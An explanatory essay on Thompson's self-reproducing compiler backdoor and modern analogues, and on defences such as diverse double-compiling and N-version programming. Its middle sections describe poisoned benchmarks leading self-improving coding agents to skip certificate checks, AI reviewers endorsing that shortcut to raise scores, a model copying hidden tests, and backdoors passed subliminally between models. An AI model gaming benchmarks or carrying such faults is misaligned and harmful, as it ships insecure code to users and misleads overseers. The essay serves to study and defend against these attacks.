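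The people involved remember the discovery differently. Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, an exchange on a Unix history mailing list, recalls that a group called PWB noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time they rebuilt it. The cause was a bug in Thompson's backdoor, which the notes on Cox's reconstruction trace to a piece of text that gained a zero byte with each copy. Thompson says the group experimented until they broke the self-copying part, but he isn't sure they ever understood what they had found. John Mashey, who used one of the infected systems, wrote in 1982 that people found the backdoor when a listing of the names in the binary included one that wasn't in the source code. Linderman (2021), replying to Thompson, also remembers the stray name and thinks the extra byte may have prompted the search. Ritchie says the infection ended when someone copied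 in a binary from another system.

How the group got the compiler is also unclear. Douglas McIlroy, another Bell Labs veteran, says in the same exchange that someone in the group noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and took it. CNCF's *"Unix Support Group" event*, an entry in a catalog of attacks on software, says Thompson lured the group with a new feature that older compilers couldn't handle.

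In one version of the discovery, the clue was the binary's size, and in the other it was a name inside the binary. Both were mistakes that Thompson could have avoided by fixing the extra byte and choosing a less revealing name, and Mashey doubted that anyone would have found the backdoor without that name. So the episode shows that people can catch such an attack, but it is weak evidence that they would catch a careful one.

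### Whether the moral holds

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that no amount of scrutiny of source code would protect anyone from untrusted code.

Thompson's moral is impossible to follow literally. A programmer who wrote an entire compiler in assembly language would still need an assembler, and Thompson noted that assemblers, loaders and even processor microcode could carry the same attack. Nobody creates all of these alone. The moral would therefore rule out trusting any software, and it gives no reason to prefer a compiler that thousands of people have tested for decades to a program from an anonymous stranger. It also addresses only sabotage, since people still make mistakes in code they write themselves.

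The demonstration supports the narrower conclusion that reading source code isn't enough to show that a binary is trustworthy if someone may have tampered with the toolchain. People can still examine the binary, as the PWB group did, or build the same source code with a second, unrelated compiler and use the result for comparison.

In response to Thompson's moral, Cox says that people now trust strangers' code all the time, whether or not they should, and that almost no one checks it. He also thinks attackers rarely need a method as sophisticated as Thompson's, because it is far easier to offer help to the overworked maintainer of a popular program. An attacker used this approach to get a backdoor into the compression software xz in 2024.

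This reply is stronger for AI-written software. Thompson had to hide the additions because people at Bell Labs read the compiler's source code. If a company has stopped reading its source code, an attacker could leave a backdoor there without hiding it. The attack would take less skill, but the evidence would stay in the source code, where a person or another AI model could find it later.

In the lecture's subtitle, Thompson puts the moral more softly and suggests that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. With an AI author, this would presumably mean trusting the company that trained the model and anyone who influenced its training data. That group is much larger and harder to identify than the handful of people who worked on the C compiler.

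### What the attack needs

A compiler backdoor of Thompson's kind has to recognize the login program and the compiler when it compiles them, which is difficult. If it looks for a very specific pattern, a small edit to either program will stop the pattern from matching. A looser pattern may match an unrelated program and break it, and the programmer who investigates may find the backdoor.

The attack therefore becomes less likely to survive as the compiler's source code changes. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that a significant change to the compiler could end the infection without anyone learning that it had existed. If each new release has a 5% chance of changing the lines that the backdoor looks for, the backdoor has about a 36% chance of surviving 20 releases (0.95^20). An attacker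 could improve those odds by writing a better pattern or by returning to update it, but returning brings a new risk of being caught.

The attack also requires every new compiler to be built with an infected one. A single build with a clean compiler ends the infection, as long as people use the result from then on. Mashey recalled that the language at Bell Labs was changing so fast that an old compiler could seldom compile the newest compiler's source code. Users therefore had to fetch the new binary as well, and an infected binary would have passed on the backdoor.

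Thompson's original attack depended on recognizing particular programs, so it would work poorly against software that AI agents keep rewriting. Claude's C compiler, for example, was new code in Rust. A backdoor hidden in the Rust compiler years earlier could not have contained a pattern written for that program. This protection is limited, because agents still build their programs with ordinary toolchains, and an attacker who wants to infect every program doesn't have to recognize any of them.

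### Infected build tools in the wild

In August 2009, antivirus companies reported a virus that infected Delphi, a programming environment for Windows. F-Secure's *0wn1ng Delphi* (2009) describes how the virus looked for versions 4 to 7 of Delphi and tampered with a library file used in building programs. Every program later compiled with that copy of Delphi contained the virus. When someone ran one of these programs on another computer with Delphi, the virus infected that copy too.

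eWeek's *Security Researchers Find Virus Targeting Delphi Programs* reported that the security company Sophos had received more than 3,000 different programs infected with the virus by August 19, and that the makers of some popular software had infected copies of Delphi. The virus did nothing except spread, and Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (2009) gives this as the reason it went unnoticed for several months.

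Like Thompson's attack, the Delphi virus caused developers with clean source code to produce infected programs. But it altered a library rather than the compiler, so a developer could remove it by restoring the library and recompiling. Internet News' *Delphi malware is an unusual threat* quotes Sophos advising that infected programs "need to be recompiled cleanly". With Thompson's compiler, recompiling spreads the backdoor. The Delphi virus also traveled between computers inside finished programs, so it didn't need anyone to rebuild Delphi.

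XcodeGhost, discovered in 2015, was a modified copy of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps. Cox explains that developers in China often downloaded Xcode from local file-sharing sites because the downloads were faster. Attackers posted their modified copy there and worked to make it the top Chinese-language search result for Xcode downloads. XcodeGhost added malicious code to every app it built, including at least two that were widely used.

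XcodeGhost did not copy itself into later versions of Xcode, so a developer could remove it by downloading the real Xcode and rebuilding the app. The attackers had tampered with a download, which Cox notes people can now detect by checking digital signatures. The Multics review had anticipated this method, warning that an attacker could send out false updates on forged stationery.

Neither case required the self-reproducing compiler that makes Thompson's attack so hard to remove. The attackers reached many programs anyway, because developers trusted their tools and had no routine way to notice that a finished program contained code that was not in its source.

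### A whole Linux distribution, without a compiler

GNU strip is a utility that removes information programs don't need to run, such as function names, from finished binaries. It never reads source code. In July 2026, Malka and colleagues showed that a tampered copy of strip could reproduce itself just as Thompson's compiler did.

They used NixOS, a Linux distribution, which is a complete operating system that its maintainers assemble from many separate programs. NixOS bootstraps its toolchain in several stages from a "seed" of roughly twenty ready-made programs, including a C compiler and strip. The finished toolchain no longer refers to anything in the seed when it runs, so the seed might seem to no longer matter.

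The researchers replaced strip in the seed with a tampered copy and left all the source code and build instructions unchanged. NixOS runs strip on almost every program it builds, including each new copy of strip. The tampered copy altered its successor, which altered the next, and the last one altered the programs that users install.

To measure how far the alteration spread, the researchers built the NixOS graphical installer, which contains 3,791 programs that a user can start from the command line. They had made the alteration print a harmless message, and every program printed it except Firefox, whose build instructions switch strip off. The alteration affected programs from C, C++, Rust, Go, Python and Lua projects, whereas a tampered C compiler would reach only programs in the languages it compiles. The installer built without errors, and no test failed when they ran the NixOS tests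 for it. A real attacker could have replaced the message with harmful code, such as code that steals the user's passwords.

This version avoids the main weakness of Thompson's because it doesn't have to recognize source code, so changes to the code don't stop it. Checking against a second compiler wouldn't expose it if the same tampered `strip` program processed both results.

Malka and colleagues identify three conditions for a tool to carry such an attack. The build must rely on a ready-made copy of the tool before making a new one from source, the old copy must modify the new one, and the new copy must go on to do the same job. These conditions aren't specific to compilers, and an AI agent that edits its own successor might meet them. The researchers examined nearly forty utilities in the NixOS build and found that, besides strip, only patchelf clearly qualifies, though two others might.

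The study has important limits. It assumed that an attacker could replace a program in the seed, which may well be the hardest part. The researchers suggest that an attacker might break into the machine that publishes the seed or mislead the maintainers, but they tried neither. Other distributions build their software differently and may not run strip by default. The prototype worked on one type of processor and did not alter shared libraries, which are files of code that many programs use. The researchers deliberately made it easy to detect, but a real attacker could keep the change dormant in everything except strip until it reached the intended target. They followed the change through one bootstrap, so nobody knows how long it would last as the maintainers updated the seed.

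Within those limits, the result means that constant rewriting doesn't offer the protection it seemed to. If an agent wrote a company's internal tool from scratch every night and built it on such a system, each new version would probably be infected, even if its source code was clean.

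## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

An AI coding agent that edits its own successor might pass on a fault much as Malka and colleagues' tampered copy of `strip` did. Such an agent consists of a model and scaffolding. The model is a huge array of numbers, called weights, that a company sets by training. The scaffolding is an ordinary program around the model that holds the model's standing instructions and tools. The agent uses the model to edit the scaffolding, and the edited version then makes the next edit.

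In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether an attacker could contaminate a coding agent that rewrites itself without touching the agent. They note that Anthropic's Claude Code already writes much of its own next version, though people review the changes.

### Three agents and a poisoned benchmark

The researchers chose three prototypes with public code: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), and Hyperagents, a successor to the first. All three work in a loop. The current version attempts a benchmark (a set of exercises with tests) and gets a score. A model reads the record of its attempts and proposes a change to the scaffolding, the agent makes the change, and the new version tries the benchmark again. The Darwin Gödel Machine can write itself new tools. In the experiments, the other two rewrote the instructions they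 give the model, and SICA first submitted each change to a committee of three AI reviewers.

Roesner and Kohno asked whether later versions of each agent would write insecure code on ordinary tasks if an attacker supplied the benchmark and controlled nothing else.

The fault the researchers studied most was skipping the certificate check in HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections. A website proves its identity with a certificate, so a program that skips the check may connect to an impostor. Secure code could pass the clean version of the benchmark, but code had to skip the check to pass the poisoned version. After several generations, the researchers gave each evolved agent ten neutral tasks, three times each, and counted how many of the 30 solutions skipped the check. Where they did two runs, the table shows both results.

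| Agent | Model | After poisoned benchmark | After clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | not run |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | not run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |

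The attack worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after Roesner and Kohno changed the agent's internal prompt. The original prompt contains instructions to look for general improvements and avoid fixes aimed at particular tasks, and in preliminary runs the agent never built a tool that could carry the fault. Roesner and Kohno removed those instructions and encouraged the agent to write tools that generate reusable code. An attacker who controls only the benchmark couldn't change the prompt, so the first three rows describe a hypothetical agent. The attack required no prompt changes for SICA and Hyperagents.

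Even the altered agent was compromised with only one of the three models. With gpt-oss-120b it built an insecure tool in one run but never used it, and with Sonnet 4.5 its tools were secure by default. Yet Sonnet 4.5 wrote insecure code every time inside SICA and Hyperagents, so secure code from a model in one agent is weak evidence that its code will be secure in another.

SICA's reviewers didn't stop the change. In the Qwen runs, all three endorsed skipping the check as a way to raise the score. In the Sonnet run, the agent called the behavior a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening the instruction, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed in place.

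The contaminated agents also skipped the check in tasks where the connection was incidental, such as fetching a user's picture or looking up a city's coordinates. They skipped it in at least 10 of 15 solutions and often in all 15, while the original agents never did.

### What failed to spread

Roesner and Kohno started with five kinds of fault and dropped three after preliminary trials on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine. In some trials the model wrote the fault even without poisoning, and in others the tools the agent proposed didn't include it.

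One of the two remaining faults was a backdoor, a keyword that made a program reveal all its records. It was the fault most like Thompson's change to the login program, and it was adopted much less than the certificate fault. Only the altered Darwin Gödel Machine with Qwen adopted it, in one run, and put it into 12 of 30 solutions. SICA and Hyperagents correctly identified the missing keyword as the reason for their low scores, but neither made adding it a general habit in the four generations tested.

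The researchers later tried two more faults, with mixed success. One skips the signature check on the tokens that websites use to recognize logged-in users. It appeared in 43 of 48 neutral solutions from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 from Hyperagents and 15 from SICA. The other loads configuration files in a way that can run code hidden inside them. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine did this in all 30 solutions, while Hyperagents used a less dangerous version in 23 and SICA in 9.

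So these agents picked up a familiar bad shortcut much more readily than an invented backdoor. That is somewhat reassuring about deliberate attacks, but less so about accidents, since a benchmark designed in good faith could happen to reward a bad shortcut and have the same effect.

### Whether it lasts, and what removes it

Roesner and Kohno tested whether clean exercises would cure a contaminated agent. They let one agent of each type evolve for several more generations under four conditions, then again counted how many of 30 solutions were insecure.

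| Further benchmark | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned one | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean one | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One designed to remove this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had no effect because insecure code passes it too. The general security benchmark included a certificate task, which the researchers had added, but the task's wording often failed to trigger the insecure behavior, so there was little pressure to drop it. Only the benchmark designed for this fault helped much, and designing it required knowing what the fault was. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA made it conditional, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its insecure tool alongside a new secure one.

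The bad instruction persisted because nothing gave the agent a reason to delete it from the file, whereas Thompson's compiler reinserted its backdoor at each rebuild. Anyone who opened the file could read the instruction in plain English. Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary code review or security scanning to catch this fault easily, though a stealthier one might get through.

Other defenses only partly worked. Giving tasks names that suggest security made every agent keep the signature check, but Hyperagents still skipped the certificate check on a task called `secure_fetch`. The researchers also gave SICA's committee a security reviewer with a veto. In the first generation, the reviewer approved the bad instruction, reasoning that the exception applied only to test environments, and half the neutral solutions were insecure. In the next generation, it objected, and all the solutions were secure.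 The researchers suggest a veto that does not depend on benchmark scores.

A more capable model isn't necessarily safer either. In early runs, Sonnet 4.5 found the hidden tests and a reference solution in the history of the files it was given, and copied from them. Because the reference solution contained the fault, Sonnet's skill at cheating made it easier to contaminate. The researchers fixed the leak before the main experiments and reported it to Hyperagents' developers.

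All of this happened in research prototypes, with models that are no longer the strongest and benchmarks in which every exercise had the fault. It is an open question whether a few faulty exercises among thousands would have the same effect.

### Growing a new agent from 926 words

If an agent's scaffolding may be contaminated, its owner could throw it away and generate new scaffolding. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) shows that this can work on a small scale. A language model wrote a 926-word specification of a coding agent, covering its commands, error handling, and the cycle in which it calls tools and reads the results. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, received the specification with a one-line request and wrote the agent as a single Python file. The new agent then received the same input and wrote another working agent. Monperrus checked both agents by hand against the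 specification.

Monperrus writes the two steps as

agent₀ = F(*s*, Claude Code)
agent₁ = F(*s*, agent₀)

where *s* is the specification and F stands for having an agent implement it. This resembles a self-hosting compiler building its successor. The two agents only have to satisfy the same specification, however, so their code can differ. Monperrus concludes that reviewers should read the specification, which takes one engineer under five minutes, and treat the code as disposable.

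Thompson's attack challenges that advice, because his victims could read clean source code and still get an infected binary. Suppose one of Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents carried out the second step. The new agent has to connect to a model over the web, and its code might well skip the certificate check, even though the specification would look clean. An impostor could then pose as the model and give the new agent instructions. But the instruction that contaminated the first agent wouldn't be in the new agent's scaffolding, so the fault would probably spread no further. Similarly, Thompson's backdoor wouldn't have passed to new versions of the compiler without the code he added to recognize the compiler.

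The formula also leaves out the model. Each agent is a thin program that sends its work to a model, which does most of the translating from specification to code. Monperrus acknowledges that a compromise of the weights, the connection to the model or the machine running the agent could spread silently through every program generated. Weights are opaque, like a compiler's binary, and a third party updates them on its own schedule. Monperrus recommends fixing the model version and logging every run. This helps investigators trace a fault afterward, but it doesn't establish that the chosen version hadn't already been compromised.

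The experiment was also small. The company StrongDM has published a specification of about 34,900 words for another agent, which suggests that longer specifications are workable. But checking the result by hand is much harder at that length.

### What counts as source code for a model

A compiler's binary is hard to read, but someone has its source code. It isn't obvious what would count as source code for an AI model's weights. Debian, a Linux distribution, faced this question because its rules require source code for the software in its main archive. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a proposal by the developer Mo Zhou, would have kept out AI models released without their training data or training software. The proposal was withdrawn, according to Debian's page for it.

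The Debian proposal's rationale compares training data to `emacs.c`, a source file of the Emacs text editor, and the finished weights to the Emacs binary. Without the data, outsiders can fine-tune a model (train it a little further) but can't reproduce it, and only its original developer can make fundamental repairs.

In *Re: Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), a reply on a Debian mailing list, one developer argued that a backdoor planted by an attacker through the training data would be hard to find even with the data, but that having the data at least makes finding it possible, perhaps with the help of other models. Another message in the thread suggests that weights might be the first software product with more than one "source code", since people fine-tune a model from its weights but retrain it from its data.

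The comparison with `emacs.c` is weak because a programmer can work out from that file what the editor will do, while nobody can predict a model's behavior in the same way by reading its training data, even with time to read it all. Experiments published since 2025 show how much a model's behavior can differ from what a reader of its training data would expect.

### Traits that pass through numbers

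In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on about 10,000 of these answers sometimes names cats as its favorite animal, though the answers never mention cats. In the original study, the preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

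The original paper also gave a mathematical reason for this condition. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small shift *d*. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the starting model's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how each output responds to each weight. A small training step that pulls the student's output toward the teacher's changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of *JᵀJd*. The overlap between that change and *d* is

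*d* · *JᵀJd* = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves in the direction of the teacher's shift, or at worst not away from it, whatever the input is about. The argument requires both models to start from the same weights, because otherwise the same shift could have a quite different effect on the student.

A model can pass on a backdoor in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained students from the same base model on about 90,000 number sequences that the teacher had generated, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, compared with a teacher rate of 95.5%, and on none of the other prompts.

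These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next symbol, which carry more information than the numbers alone. A student that saw only the numbers needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. In a separate test, the researchers tried to pass on letter-counting skill to a model with a different base, and nothing transferred. They present their results as proof that such transfer is possible and don't claim that it happens in commercial training.

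Replications have produced mixed evidence on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it often disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing, and also when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when training all the weights, at least in a small model with 160 million weights.

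Tang and colleagues also found that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference for an animal without sharing its base model. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students trained on the teacher's numbers preferred the target animal more than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points over a matched control. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control, typically by less than one point over the matched control. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage over pairs with different ones.

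Biases can pass between models from different companies through ordinary prose. In earlier work, filtered, concise answers to everyday questions carried a bias this way, and filters that checked one answer at a time couldn't reliably catch it. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) instead averages a numerical summary of meaning over the whole dataset and compares it with clean answers. When a clean copy of the teacher (the model that wrote the answers) was available, a word related to the bias was among the 20 closest matches in 97% of cases. When the teacher was unknown, that fell to 57%.

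A model may be able to pick up a trait that isn't in its training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI judge scored a student model's own attempts, and the student sometimes picked up the judge's trait through the scores. The study tested 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and trait, and did not establish transfer in many of them.

### How close this comes to Thompson's attack

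Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor with every build, as long as its pattern matched the compiler's source code. Subliminal learning is much less reliable. The French backdoor kept about a quarter of its strength after one step. If each later student lost the same proportion, the second student would show the backdoor on about 6% of triggering prompts and the third on about 1.4%, though Dubiński and colleagues didn't test this. The bad instructions in SICA and Hyperagents lasted far better, because each new version inherited them as text.

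Thompson's compiler also had to recognize two particular programs, and a rewrite of either could have broken the match. A contaminated agent tends to write insecure connections in whatever program it works on, so rewriting those programs doesn't stop it. This also makes the tendency easy to find, because anyone who asked a fully contaminated agent for a simple page-fetching program and read the result would see the fault on the first try. The French backdoor is more like Thompson's, because a tester who never used a woman's name would see nothing unusual.

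Thompson had to alter the compiler itself, but Roesner and Kohno's attacker only supplied exercises. Malka and colleagues cite Sergey Bratus and colleagues' argument that any program that reads untrusted input can carry an attack like Thompson's. Coding agents read a lot of such input, including benchmarks, documentation and other people's code.

Whether people can find the fault depends on where it is. In the self-modifying agents, it was in instructions and tools that anyone could read, so people missed it only if they didn't look. Subliminal learning puts the fault in a model's weights, where people can't find it by reading, and the training data may look harmless too. None of these experiments produced a model whose weights made it both write insecure code and pass that habit to its successor. Dubiński and colleagues came closest when they steered a teacher model to cheat at a computer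 chess game and trained student models on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

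## Diverse double-compiling and whether versions fail independently

A second, unrelated compiler can reveal a backdoor like Thompson's, which survives when a compiler is rebuilt with itself. Henry Spencer outlined the method in a short mailing-list post in 1998. David A. Wheeler of the Institute for Defense Analyses worked out the details in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), which also reports the first public trial. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), added a formal proof and a trial on GCC.

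### Compiling the compiler twice

Suppose a tester has the binary of a self-hosting compiler (A) and its source code (S), and wants to know whether A contains anything that S does not. Compiling S with another compiler (T) and comparing the result with A wouldn't settle this, because two honest compilers almost always turn the same source code into different instructions. Wheeler's method gets around the problem by compiling S twice:

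1. Compile S with A and check that the output is identical to A. This is a control, because a compiler that can't reproduce itself won't pass the later comparison either. An infected compiler can pass this step.
2. Compile S with T, which the tester trusts.
3. Compile S again, this time with the compiler that step 2 produced.
4. Compare the output of step 3 with A, bit for bit.

The compiler from step 2 contains different instructions from A, because T generated them. But it is a translation of S, so it should behave as S specifies, and so should A if A has not been tampered with. Two compilers that behave identically will produce identical output from the same input, so if both compile S, both should produce A.

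Suppose S describes a compiler that adds 1 with the `lea` instruction, as GCC did for `increment`, while T uses `add`. S itself contains additions, for example to count lines, so a binary built from S will use `lea` or `add` for them depending on which compiler built it.

| Binary | Compiler that built it from S | How its own code adds 1 | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if clean | Clean copy of A | `lea` | No |
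| A, if infected | Infected copy of A | `lea` | Yes |
| Output of step 2 | T | `add` | No |
| Output of step 3 | Output of step 2 | `lea` | No |

The output of step 3 matches a clean A exactly and differs from an infected one. The tester never runs A in steps 2 and 3, so a backdoor in A cannot copy itself.

If T contained the same backdoor as A, the backdoor would pass through both compilations and the final output would match the infected A, so the test would miss the attack. If T contained a different backdoor that affected S, the final output would not match A even if A was clean.

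Often an older version of the compiler built A. In that case, the tester compiles the older version's source code with T and uses the result to compile S.

### What the proof establishes

Wheeler wrote the argument in formal logic, used an automated theorem prover to find three proofs, and had a separate program check them. The main theorem is that if the final output equals A, then A does what S specifies and nothing else. It assumes that T translates its input accurately and that the source code describes a compiler able to translate S accurately. The tester also needs genuine copies of A and S, and machines that nobody has rigged to affect the test.

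The second theorem is that without tampering, the final output and A always match, provided the compiler is deterministic and its source code means the same thing to T as to the compiler that originally built it. The third shows that one of the second theorem's assumptions follows from simpler ones when a still earlier compiler is involved.

Determinism matters mainly when the outputs don't match, because the mismatch might come from a timestamp or a random choice as easily as from a backdoor. A match supports the conclusion even without determinism.

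A match doesn't show that S is free of bugs or backdoors. Wheeler argues that people can then look for them in the source code, which is much easier to read than a binary. This is little help to a company whose engineers don't read source code, unless they can check it another way.

The proof also assumes that T compiles this source code accurately. T can otherwise be slow, full of bugs or even malicious. Wheeler compares a passed test to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one. To beat the test, an attacker would have to plant a matching backdoor in T without knowing which compiler the tester would choose. The tester could use a compiler older than A, write one in secret, or repeat the test with several.

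AI could make it easier to get a second compiler for the test. Wheeler suggests writing a new one if no existing compiler can compile S, since it only has to handle that one program. That was a lot of work in 2009, but Claude's C compiler took two weeks to write. Such a compiler may be good enough for this test even if it is too unreliable for general use, because most of its errors would cause a mismatch, which would waste the tester's time but not hide a backdoor.

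### Trials on Tiny C, Lisp and GCC

For the 2005 paper, Wheeler tested Tiny C, a small C compiler, with GCC as the trusted compiler. At first the binaries didn't match, for two reasons. Tiny C had a bug in how it converted certain numbers, so when it compiled itself, the new compiler chose a six-byte form of some instructions where three bytes would do. Tiny C also stored a certain kind of zero in 12 bytes but set only 10 of them, leaving junk in the other two. After Wheeler changed the source code to avoid both problems, the binaries were identical.

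Neither problem was sabotage, and the number-conversion bug was already on Tiny C's to-do list. To test the method on a real attack, Wheeler used a pair of small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one clean and one with a self-copying backdoor. Both could reproduce themselves. Double-compiling the clean source gave a binary identical to the clean compiler and different from the infected one. A listing of the differences showed that the infected compiler contained code to look for a login program, which a clean compiler should not have.

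GCC was much harder. Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried the copies that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built them for anyone to reproduce them. Wheeler therefore built a fresh copy of GCC 3.0.4 as the suspect compiler and used Intel's C compiler as T. Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile some newer versions of GCC, which ruled them out.

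The GCC binaries didn't match at first either. GCC stored the build folder's name in the finished binary, so the name had to be the same for each build. Contrary to its documentation, GCC's build process did not recompile one library in the second round, so the finished compiler contained code produced by two different compilers. After Wheeler fixed this, the results were identical.

The trial showed that the method works on a large industrial compiler. It didn't show that any copy of GCC in general use was clean, since Wheeler had built the compiler he tested for the trial. It also left out the assembler, the linker and the operating system. Wheeler proposes treating every doubtful program as part of the compiler, up to the whole operating system if necessary, but this requires the source code for all of it.

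### Certificates made of prime numbers

Silva and Pereira (2025), in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, object that double-compiling fails if an attacker has compromised both compilers. They propose a check that doesn't need a second compiler and is based on a numbering scheme the logician Kurt Gödel used in 1931.

The scheme turns a sequence of symbols into a single number. Each symbol has a code, and each position in the sequence has a prime number: 2 for the first, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and so on. If the codes for *a*, + and *b* are 4, 3 and 7, then *a* + *b* becomes

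2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000.

Every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes, so anyone can recover the expression from the number.

Silva and Pereira's compiler, Charon, calculates one such number from the source code and another from the compiled instructions. For example, a `return` statement in the source gets the same code as the pair of instructions that carries it out in the compiled program. If the two numbers are equal, the compiler has translated every statement in order and added nothing. An extra instruction for a backdoor would change the second number.

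This works because Charon translates each construct in a fixed way. Its version of C has no recursion or pointer arithmetic, and even *x* + *y* and *y* + *x* get different numbers. An optimizing compiler such as GCC rearranges code so freely that the numbers for the source and the compiled code would rarely match. The programs that calculate the numbers must also be trusted, though their rules are short.

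### From identical binaries to similar behavior

AI-written programs go through ordinary toolchains, which testers can check by Wheeler's method, but they can't use it to check the AI model. If a company checks one model's program by asking a second model for the same program, the two programs will almost certainly differ, as the outputs of two compilers do. Unlike with compilers, no further step would make them identical.

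Monperrus's method of having one agent write the next doesn't provide such a step, because the code can differ each time. Charon's numbers don't help either, because a request in English doesn't correspond to a fixed set of instructions. The company can only run the two programs and compare what they do.

In N-version programming, which engineers have used since 1978, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, and the versions run side by side. If one of three gives a wrong answer, the other two outvote it. This resembles Csmith's differential testing, but it continues while the software is in use.

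Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that cost long limited N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems, because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the method again. For some kinds of software, the versions already exist. Regehr's blog gives the example of the dozens of C compilers.

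Voting only helps if the versions don't fail at the same time. Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, showed that the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as versions are added, provided they fail independently.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment in detail. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a Pascal program without communicating with each other. The program received radar readings, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile.

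Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and then ran on a million more, equivalent to about 20 years of operation if an unusual event occurred every ten minutes. Two or more versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later study by the same group traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

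Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter version of the method, with rules that keep the teams apart and explicit requirements for diversity. Knight and Leveson's students worked apart but all used one language, so the experiment did not show whether more diversity would have helped.

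However, there is a reason to expect coincident failures even between programmers who have nothing in common, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee developed this argument mathematically. In simplified form, let *q*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input *x*. Two programmers who work separately both fail on that input with probability *q*(*x*)². The average over all inputs is

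E[*q*²] = (E[*q*])² + Var(*q*).

If programs failed independently, the first term alone would give the rate at which two fail together. The second term, the variance of *q*, is positive unless every input is equally hard. Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, 10% of programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs on average. Two programs fail together on 0.1% of inputs, ten times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently.

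Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail. Showing that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours would take about as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely. Les Hatton later argued that extra versions can still improve reliability when their failures are correlated, by an amount that depends on how strong the correlation is.

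### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 versions from the original specification. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

On the million further tests, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, including every version written by Codex. But two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 if failures were independent. This gap understates the dependence between versions, because most of the expected 115 comes from one very faulty version that failed 10,469 times. The 13 Pascal versions had 419 coincident failures, compared with fewer than three expected under independence.

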